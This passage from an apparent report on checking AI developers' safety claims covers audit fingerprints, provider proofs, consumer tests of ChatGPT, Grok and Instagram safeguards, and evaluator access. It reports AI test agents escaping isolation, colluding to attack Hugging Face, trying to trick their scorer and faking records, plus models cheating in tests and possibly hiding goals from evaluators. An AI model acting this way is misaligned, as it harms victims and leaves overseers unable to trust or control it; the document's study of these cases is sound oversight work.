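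An auditor can use the service's recorded answers from an earlier audit as a reference. Gao and colleagues suggest using such records to detect changes over time, and Fang and colleagues found in retests that this can work for months. All 16 of their original fingerprints remained valid for seven weeks. After nine weeks, Qwen3.5-397B's answers differed from the recorded ones 7.8% of the time, up from 1.7%, and they found the same shift on the official service. After almost six months, ten of eleven models still matched, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

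Auditors who measure a refusal rate should therefore record a fingerprint on the same day, since it costs little. If the fingerprint later changes, the old result may no longer apply. Invited evaluators could also fingerprint a model they test before release, then compare that fingerprint with the released model's instead of taking the developer's word that the two models match. But a fingerprint can't show that the auditor was querying the advertised model in the first place.

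The prompts also have to resemble those in the audit. A question about a boiling point would not have triggered ChatGPT's router for emotional topics, so a fingerprint made of such questions could match perfectly while another model answered every message about distress. Gao and colleagues' test can use any prompts, including those from the audit.

A substitution that affects only some requests is harder to detect. In simulations based on recorded answers, the reseller had to divert at least 22% to 75% of requests, depending on the models, before one round of Fang and colleagues' questions detected the substitution 95% of the time. A second round lowered that threshold to between 15% and 55%. Anthropic's routing fault affected between 0.8% and 16% of requests, so even if those requests had gone to an entirely different model, a test like this would probably have missed it most of the time.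 Auditors will also miss a substitution that lasts an hour unless they test during that hour, and a provider that recognises them can always give them the real model.

### Asking the provider for proof

Inflated token counts are an extreme case of what a model's outputs can't reveal. Developers charge by the token, and many charge for reasoning that the customer never sees. If a model uses 2,000 hidden tokens and the company bills for 3,000, the answer is the same word for word, so comparing answers can't detect the overcharge.

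*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers prove how they handled a random sample of requests. The provider first publishes a hash of its model, a short string that would change if anyone altered the weights but doesn't reveal them. For every request, it records the scores the model gave to possible next tokens and sends the customer a hash of those scores along with the answer. The auditor poses as a customer, receives an answer and only then asks for proof. If the provider altered its records at that point, they would no longer match the hash it had sent.

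The proof has to allow for rounding errors, which can make the same model give slightly different scores on different runs. A tiny difference can change one word and then the rest of the answer. The provider therefore reruns the original, full-precision model, makes it follow the words of the answer already given, and compares the two sets of scores at each step. When the genuine Llama3-70B had written the answer, the scores differed by more than a set threshold at 0.017% of steps, compared with 1.7% for a copy quantised to 8 bits and 11% for a much smaller Llama model.

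Auditors don't need to check many requests. Suppose a provider cheats on one request in ten and the check detects only 1% of the altered answers. Each audited request then has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider, so auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching it at least once. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the check detected between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from quantised models and at least 42% of answers from smaller models.

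The proof also verifies the token count, because it covers every step the model took, including the hidden ones. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that padding the bill amounts to running a different model with extra, useless steps, but they didn't test this in an experiment.

The scheme requires the provider's cooperation, so query access alone is not enough. It assumes that a dishonest provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests, so a provider that altered only a few answers for some other reason could easily escape detection. The prototype slowed the ordinary service by 1% or less, but producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. The prototype also relied on a protected area of the processor instead of a purely mathematical proof, so the auditor has to trust the hardware.

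A published hash commits the provider to one model but doesn't show that the model is safe. The hash would be more useful if the evaluators who tested the model before release had also recorded it, because customers could then connect the test results to the model answering their queries. Even then, the proof would cover only the model's computation, not a filter that blocks requests before they reach the model.

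## Outside tests of advertised safeguards in AI products

Consumer groups, journalists and academics often test a finished product without trying to find out which model is behind it. They pick a safeguard a company has announced, turn the company's wording into test cases, run them as an ordinary user would, and publish the number of failures along with the company's reply. If a company tells parents that strangers can't message a teenager, the testers open one account as a teenager and another as a stranger, and try to send a message. The testers get the same result a customer would, whatever mix of models, filters and settings handles the attempt.

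### Instagram's safety features for teenagers

Arturo Béjar, a former safety executive at Meta, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested Instagram's safety tools in 2025. They started from Meta's own list of 53 tools, according to *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report published by the child-safety campaign group Fairplay. They tested 47, leaving out four that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons.

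For each feature, the testers wrote a scenario and ran it with accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent, and adults or other teenagers who tried to contact the first teenager. They left the teenager's account on its default settings, as a parent might, and tested it when it was new and again two weeks later.

The testers found that eight of Instagram's 47 safety features worked as advertised and nine worked with notable limitations. The other 30, or 64%, were ineffective or no longer existed. This is good evidence that Meta's list overstated what Instagram offered. But because the 64% includes withdrawn features, it isn't the chance that a feature will fail a teenager who relies on it.

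Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called some of the ratings "dangerously misleading", according to Daily Sabah. He said teenagers with the new protections had seen less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Stone and the testers could both be right, since a few working features, such as making accounts private by default, might account for most of the improvement. But outsiders can't check his statement without Meta's data, and Fairplay complains that Meta could easily publish such measurements but chooses not to.

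A follow-up in 2026 covered Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* describes 51 of 86 features as broken, buried or missing. The Social Science Research Council says the researchers asked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. According to Egypt Independent, TikTok replied that an internal review had found its features "working as intended". This is a different standard from the researchers', because a feature can work as its engineers intended without doing what the company told parents it would.

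### Grok after the January 2026 restrictions

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI faced an international outcry because its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised pictures of real women and some children. On 14 January, xAI posted that it had taken technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from letting users alter pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

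The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and told Grok that the person had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had also told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person.

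The reporters ran this first batch between 14 and 16 January, so some of the restrictions might not yet have taken effect. They ran a second batch on 27 and 28 January, five days after they first asked xAI for comment. Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of those 43 attempts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

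Grok failed to produce such an image in 24 attempts across both batches, but not all of these were refusals. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven. In others it returned a generic error, didn't respond, or drew a different person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly identical requests, so the prompts were not unusually hard for a safeguard to recognise.

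xAI did not answer detailed questions and repeatedly sent a standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies". It could have made a better defence from its own wording. "The Grok account" may mean only the public account that replies to posts on X, and Reuters found that this account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images. The test therefore refuted the broad claim in Bloomberg Law's headline, which many readers probably took the announcement to mean, but not the narrower sentence that xAI wrote. A tester who works from an announcement should try to test both readings.

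### ChatGPT and self-harm

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, posed as three 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drugs or alcohol. Each persona had 20 prompts written in advance. The researchers collected 1,200 responses and judged more than half of them harmful, according to Vilcarino's *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time* (2025). PBS reported that OpenAI did not directly address the findings but said it was working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations.

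The result refutes any claim that ChatGPT reliably protects a child who raises these subjects, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT gives harmful answers to half of the real teenagers who raise them. All 1,200 responses came from 60 prompts that the researchers chose, and the researchers also decided what counted as harmful.

Later in 2025 the group compared two OpenAI models on prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and the older GPT-4o to 52. If the answers were independent, two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. The results therefore don't establish the headline's claim that GPT-5 is worse, although they are evidence against any claim that it was much safer.

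OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version and had used the API instead of ChatGPT. The first objection is partly fair, since a test of an old version can't show that an update has failed. But developers change their models so often that almost every published test is out of date by the time anyone reads it. If a company says it has since fixed the problem, the testers can check that new claim by running the same prompts again, as Reuters did with Grok.

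Whether API tests misrepresent the consumer app depends on the product. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran 420 adversarial conversations in English and French with chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. In 145 of them, the chatbot produced the harmful content in full. They tested the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models through both the API and the consumer app. OpenAI's models failed in 62% of the API tests but only 38% of the app tests, which supports OpenAI's objection to API testing. Google's failed in 62% of the API tests and 67% of the app tests, so testing only Gemini's API would not have overstated the app's failure rate.

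Even OpenAI's result is hard to interpret. The app mostly used a smaller model than the one Steel and colleagues had tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so they couldn't tell whether the app was safer because of its extra safeguards or because of its model. The reason matters little to ChatGPT users, but it matters to people who use other companies' apps built on OpenAI's API, who may not get ChatGPT's extra safeguards.

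### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it turns on for ChatGPT accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is one of the most thorough tests of an advertised AI safeguard so far, partly because the group had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts for five weeks before the launch. After the launch, it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of account. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half of them before the launch.

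Some of the protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch, and it generally did not give instructions for self-harm or restrictive eating. But it took part in violent role-play in the first person, which it should not do under OpenAI's published rules for users under 18, even if the role-play isn't graphic. In one case it did so right after saying that it wouldn't. That transcript alone shows that the model doesn't always follow the rule.

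For its tests on mental health, Common Sense Media had three psychiatrists decide in advance which of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. They chose 201. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its responses to these before the launch and 23% afterwards, but the change varied greatly by topic:

| Topic | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
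| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Common Sense Media's main complaint was that ChatGPT missed 26% of warranted referrals after the launch, but it had already missed 23% before, so most of the problem was not new. A response counted as adequate if it pointed to a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical resource. The share of responses that advised talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings might not be responsible for the differences. It also did not measure how often its graders agreed with one another.

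*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information for users under 18 over the same period. This and the test result could both be true. If twice as many teenagers asked ChatGPT about drugs as about depression, then at the rates in the table, the share of responses naming a hotline across those two topics would rise from 24% to 40%, even though it fell almost to zero for depression. Only OpenAI knows the real mix of topics. An outside test can show that responses about depression became less likely to name a hotline, but not whether the average teenager in a crisis became more or less likely to see one.

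### The dispute over parental alerts

Parents who link their account to their child's can receive what OpenAI calls "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". To see what triggers an alert, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account and had testers pose as teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert.

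OpenAI replied that newly linked accounts need about three hours before they can send alerts. It said most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Common Sense Media checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it didn't say how many. According to Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), the testers also saw failures well after the first three hours.

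OpenAI's objection is a good one for the accounts it covers, but it doesn't explain the failures on the other accounts. OpenAI also updated its help page to mention the delay only after it saw a draft of the findings. Until then, a parent who had just linked an account would have had no reason to expect the delay.

Common Sense Media's suggested explanation for the failed alerts is less well supported. In its wider testing, it received four alerts, all on accounts that had already sent many prompts on sensitive topics over several weeks. It concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than how serious a message is. But those accounts had also been linked for much longer than the new ones, and they were paid, while the new ones were free. The testers could separate these explanations by linking new free and paid accounts, leaving them unused for a day, and then repeating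 the conversations.

Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to guide a student through homework instead of doing it. Common Sense Media's testers found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting one word from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Axios that it had designed Study Hours to be flexible. Its help page supports this, since it describes Study Hours as controlling how new chats start, a point Common Sense Media itself makes. The test shows that the feature is weak and that its name may mislead parents, but it doesn't refute what OpenAI wrote.

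OpenAI also says it can recognise teenagers who have registered as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never switched to the teen version, even after the testers repeatedly said they were 13. According to Fried, OpenAI says the system uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection. The test was therefore too short to refute OpenAI's claim, but it did show that a 13-year-old could spend a week without the full teen protections.

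OpenAI also said that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. The testers' conversations were more explicit and persistent than most teenagers' would be, so the failure counts don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. But emergency alerts are meant for unusual conversations, and a very explicit one should be the easiest to detect. Common Sense Media has its own possible conflict of interest, since it campaigns on children's use of technology and, as ABC News notes, receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates.

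### Expert tests of safeguards against misuse

Testers who pose as teenagers learn little about whether a safeguard would stop a skilled person who wanted help with a biological weapon. Governments and developers use specialists to test that. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though they were becoming harder to find in some models. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

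The first finding refutes any claim that the safeguards of those systems were unbreakable. The second supports the more modest claim that a developer has made its safeguards much harder to break. Hours of expert effort are a more useful measure here than a failure rate, but the number depends on who the experts are, what access they have and what they learned from earlier systems. The institute didn't name the two models, so a customer can't use the comparison to choose between products.

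### Safeguards that act after the answer

Even after a successful jailbreak, a company can suspend the account, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or call the police. Outside testers can rarely see these steps. The Decoder reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons and that some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. Testing only ChatGPT's answers would not have revealed the suspensions.

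A tester might notice a ban on their own account, but a short test may end before it happens. One of the alerts that Common Sense Media received before the launch arrived three days after the first serious message. Parental alerts are unusual because they go to someone outside the company, so testers can look for them. If a company reports a user to the police, nobody tells the user. It would be unwise to test this by sending a threatening message, and an outsider who did so and heard nothing couldn't conclude that the company did nothing.

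Suspending an account may stop someone who needs weeks of help with a complicated project, but it can't take back a dangerous answer the person has already read. A company that relies on monitoring accounts can therefore fairly object to a test that counts only bad answers, but it would need to publish figures on how quickly it acts and how many cases it misses.

### Costs, contracts and the law

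Sending the queries is often the least demanding part of a product test. Common Sense Media had at least three experts review the response to each of its mental-health prompts, and the Instagram testers had to keep accounts running for two weeks. Consumer apps also limit how many messages a customer can send. If a company suspends the accounts halfway through a test, the testers have results only for the prompts they had already sent.

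The company would often be within its rights to suspend a tester. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers from bypassing its rate limits or safety measures, which jailbreak testers usually try to do. Testers who pose as children or open several accounts may break other rules.

Breaking a company's terms of service is less likely to be a crime in the United States than it seemed in 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues warned about fake accounts. Sandvig and other researchers later took the question to court, and in 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, and a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research,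 but a study of a chatbot's advice on eating disorders may not qualify.

Some tests are illegal even if the company's terms allow them. Steel and colleagues based their audit on a Canadian bill that covers seven types of harm, but they left out one of these, child sexual abuse material, because of its legal status. In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal exception that would let authorised bodies test whether AI models can produce such material.

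Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and report their findings responsibly, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second promise is harder to keep because a company has to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting has a drawback for auditors, because the company learns which accounts to watch.

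In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their software, published a standard safe-harbour agreement for AI research. Companies that adopt the agreement authorise good-faith testing, promise not to take legal action over it and waive terms that would prohibit it. Adoption is voluntary, so testers don't have these protections if the company behind a product hasn't signed up.

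OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that give researchers free API credits. The credits reduce the cost of a large test but don't by themselves exempt anyone from the usage rules. An API test also doesn't cover the extra safeguards in ChatGPT, so OpenAI could raise the same objection it made to the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to let independent groups test its products for child safety before and after release, and to share the results of its own safety tests.

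## Which published claims outsiders can check, and what access evaluators have had

Common Sense Media could test ChatGPT for Teens because OpenAI had described its protections clearly enough to turn them into test cases. Developers' claims are often much harder for outsiders to check. Chaudhury's audit scored 61 claims from 16 public documents on a six-field rubric for reproducibility and judged only 21% of them directly verifiable. Claims failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the developer had left out part of the test procedure, or outsiders couldn't access the setting where the developer ran the test. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address these problems.

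Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Its 61 claims are too few for a precise rate, and even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The audit also measures what developers disclose, and a claim that nobody can check may still be true.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined a larger set of 412 claims, taken from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and from 24 reports by the benchmark project HELM. Mahule rated 38.1% of all claims as well supported, but only 26.3% of safety claims. These figures aren't comparable with Chaudhury's 21%, because a claim can be well supported even if outsiders don't have enough information to repeat the test.

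### Checking one claim

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a useful example because anyone can download its weights. OpenAI says in the model card that the default version does not reach the company's "indicative thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

Of the three common reasons a claim can't be checked, missing access is the least serious here, because an outsider can run the model, inspect its activations and train it further. The procedure is a bigger obstacle, since repeating OpenAI's tests exactly would require the same questions, settings and scoring rules. The main obstacle is the claim's wording, because OpenAI has not published what a model must do to count as High.

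METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards, among other things. It later said that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. Without a published definition of High, nobody outside the company can disprove its claim that a model is below that level. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. If an outsider showed that gpt-oss-120b beat the experts on all four, OpenAI could still say that the model was below High.

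Outsiders can't check this claim because it lacks a definition, and more access to the model would not help. OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra's score on bugs from OpenAI's own research is precise, but outsiders can't check it because the company keeps the bugs private.

A missing definition should be easier to fix, since a developer can publish a threshold without revealing anything about how its model works. Permanent thresholds are awkward because developers add new tests over time. METR suggests developers could update the thresholds regularly, as long as they show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. A threshold also needs a justification. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, developers' results often look strong, but developers usually don't explain why those results mean that a model is safe.

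*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers would list every safety claim in a paper and, where safe, release the prompts, code, data, scoring rules and model version needed to repeat the test. A confidential panel would examine material too sensitive to publish. If that was also impossible, the researchers would have to explain why, and they couldn't rely on the claim to show a model was fit for release.

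Such rules would make more claims checkable, but they would apply only to conference papers, and developers make most of their safety claims in system cards.

### What evaluators have been given

In early 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, through an API, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). A comparison from late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found that several developers had gone further. It drew on public documents and the companies' own answers to a survey:

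| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Could evaluators publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Version from before release, through an API | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks | Freely on the released model, otherwise after review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries with filters disabled | Three to five weeks | Not stated; Google's staff wrote the reports |
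| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated | Freely after release |

The institute found no information about external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. None of the five developers in the table reported giving evaluators activations or gradients, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists as examples of adequate access. Nearly all the access in the table is what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, though it is much better than a customer's.

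Google's testers could choose their own methods and had a higher query limit than customers. But they handed their data and analyses to Google, whose own experts rated how serious the harms were and wrote the reports. Google also paid the testers and did not name them, so readers could not ask them whether they agreed with Google's conclusions.

Contracts can prevent evaluators from reporting what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements, which require evaluators to get written approval before publishing and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An evaluator could therefore discover that a claim was false and be unable to report it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved detailed reports by several evaluators. It deserves some credit for publishing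 the terms, since the public rarely sees such contracts.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain about that secrecy, among other things, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. When developers allowed more access, they could strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators published. Several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing, but the published contracts and survey answers support their description.

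Access improved during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR didn't need the developers' approval to publish. The published report still left out some supporting context and didn't mark each omission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also warns against exit clauses, which could let a developer block the publication of bad findings.

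The improvement has been uneven across companies and evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its external testing, but gave no company more than a C+ in that category. xAI described its external testing in the earlier survey but did not answer the new one. OpenAI gave four private firms grey-box access to Astra's safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute ran out of time to finish its tests.

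### Confirming a developer's work and testing independently

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing a model independently. Outsiders can confirm the work by repeating the developer's tests, reviewing the design of those tests, or examining the argument from the results to the conclusion. In an independent test, which the Forum calls a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods.

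Each way of checking a claim has limits. Repeating a test requires a nearly identical model and complete instructions, which outsiders often can't get. Someone who reviews only the test's design will miss mistakes the developer made while running it. Reviewing only the developer's argument means trusting documents that describe how the safeguards are meant to work. Independent testers can find problems the developer never looked for, but their results don't show whether the developer did what it reported. People with query access are mostly limited to independent testing. In the three cases below, the reviewers relied on material that no customer could have obtained.

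### Anthropic's report on sabotage

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that it would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. It also read a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and got answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier, similar review, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees.

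METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found parts of the argument weak. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model could probably tell the tests were artificial. It also objected that the main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

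Internal information from Anthropic changed METR's view on several points. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had then done a basic check of those. Partly because of this, METR downgraded a significant objection to a minor one. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of covert sabotage, and said that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

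An ordinary user could not have learned any of this by querying Opus 4.6, but some of the most important evidence was public. Anthropic's system card mentioned the changed survey answers, and METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Users could also have seen some of the model's bad behaviour. In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and the earlier Opus 4.5 cheated in five, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. The withheld passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, so internal evidence mattered more for particular steps in the argument than for the overall conclusions.

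Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its report but didn't do so. METR reworded one minor point at Anthropic's request. Anthropic also revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

### OpenAI's open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the model to be more dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI did this itself and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat the work, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review its methods instead.

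The reviewers saw a draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. They also questioned the researchers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

Some of the changes affected the evidence directly. An early version of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also trained the model on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, to bring out more of its ability on that test. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and had only partly met the sixth, a request for a clear definition of High.

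METR evaluated OpenAI's method but did not itself retrain gpt-oss-120b or judge whether OpenAI should release it, so its review isn't independent confirmation that the model was safe. Chatting with the finished model would have shown how the default version behaved, but not what it could do after hostile training. A well-equipped group could have downloaded the weights and repeated the experiment, but only after the release, when OpenAI could no longer take them back.

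### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

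METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined an attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record to show a different command from the one they had run. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments.

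An ordinary user could have learned almost none of this. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and even the investigators couldn't query it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the exercises. A customer could have tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on an impossible exercise, but would not have learned that hundreds of agents were dividing up the work and recruiting one another. Hugging Face, the victim, published a timeline of the intrusion, but outsiders can't tell from its records why the agents did it.

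The investigators also depended on what OpenAI gave them. For their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and they substantially revised their report. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove almost any non-public information from the published version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The agreed scope didn't include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so readers can't use the report to settle claims about that.

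The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' deception too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The broad findings are probably sound because the messages and transcripts support one another, but finer judgements about what the agents intended are less certain.

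### Whether companies act on outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what happened after outsiders reported problems. A team led by Stephen Casper identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of these met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

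The study counted a response only if a company announced a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and said it was responding to the finding. Companies can fix problems without announcing it, so the 86% is not the share of findings they ignored. Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that government institutes in the UK and the United States found before release and developers then fixed. The study is better evidence that the public usually can't tell whether a company has acted than that companies ignore findings.

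Casper and his co-authors found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport.

Outsiders can look for an unannounced fix by repeating the test that exposed the flaw, as Reuters did with Grok. They can't do this with a model the company never released, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

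## Access that would verify what queries cannot

Verifying claims about real traffic, unreleased models or a company's own conduct requires access that only the developer can grant. Giving an auditor access to everything would be slow and expensive, and few claims require it. The minimum access needed depends mainly on the type of claim.

### The least access for each type of claim

To verify a behaviour claim, such as "the safeguards block X", an auditor needs to see each filter's output and to query the model with the filters switched off. A customer can already measure how often attacks get through the whole product. Testing the layers separately shows how much protection would remain if attackers learned to evade one of them. Suppose 1% of attacks get through the product, but the model answers 60% of the same attacks when the filters are off. The filters then provide most of the protection,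 and one good method of evading them would remove it.

No kind of access can verify that a model never does something. An auditor who suspects a hidden trigger should also ask for the training data, which is where an automated monitor found the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger had planted. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to remain very hard to detect through queries, even for an auditor who has the full training data. That seems too pessimistic if nobody has disguised the training examples, but a developer that meant to deceive would probably disguise them.

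To verify a rate that a developer reports from a test, an auditor needs the prompts, the grading rules, the exact model version and the developer's records of the original run. The auditor can then rerun a random sample of the test and look for runs the developer left out. Output probabilities help if the reported rate is very low, because they show how likely a harmful answer was even when the model didn't give one.

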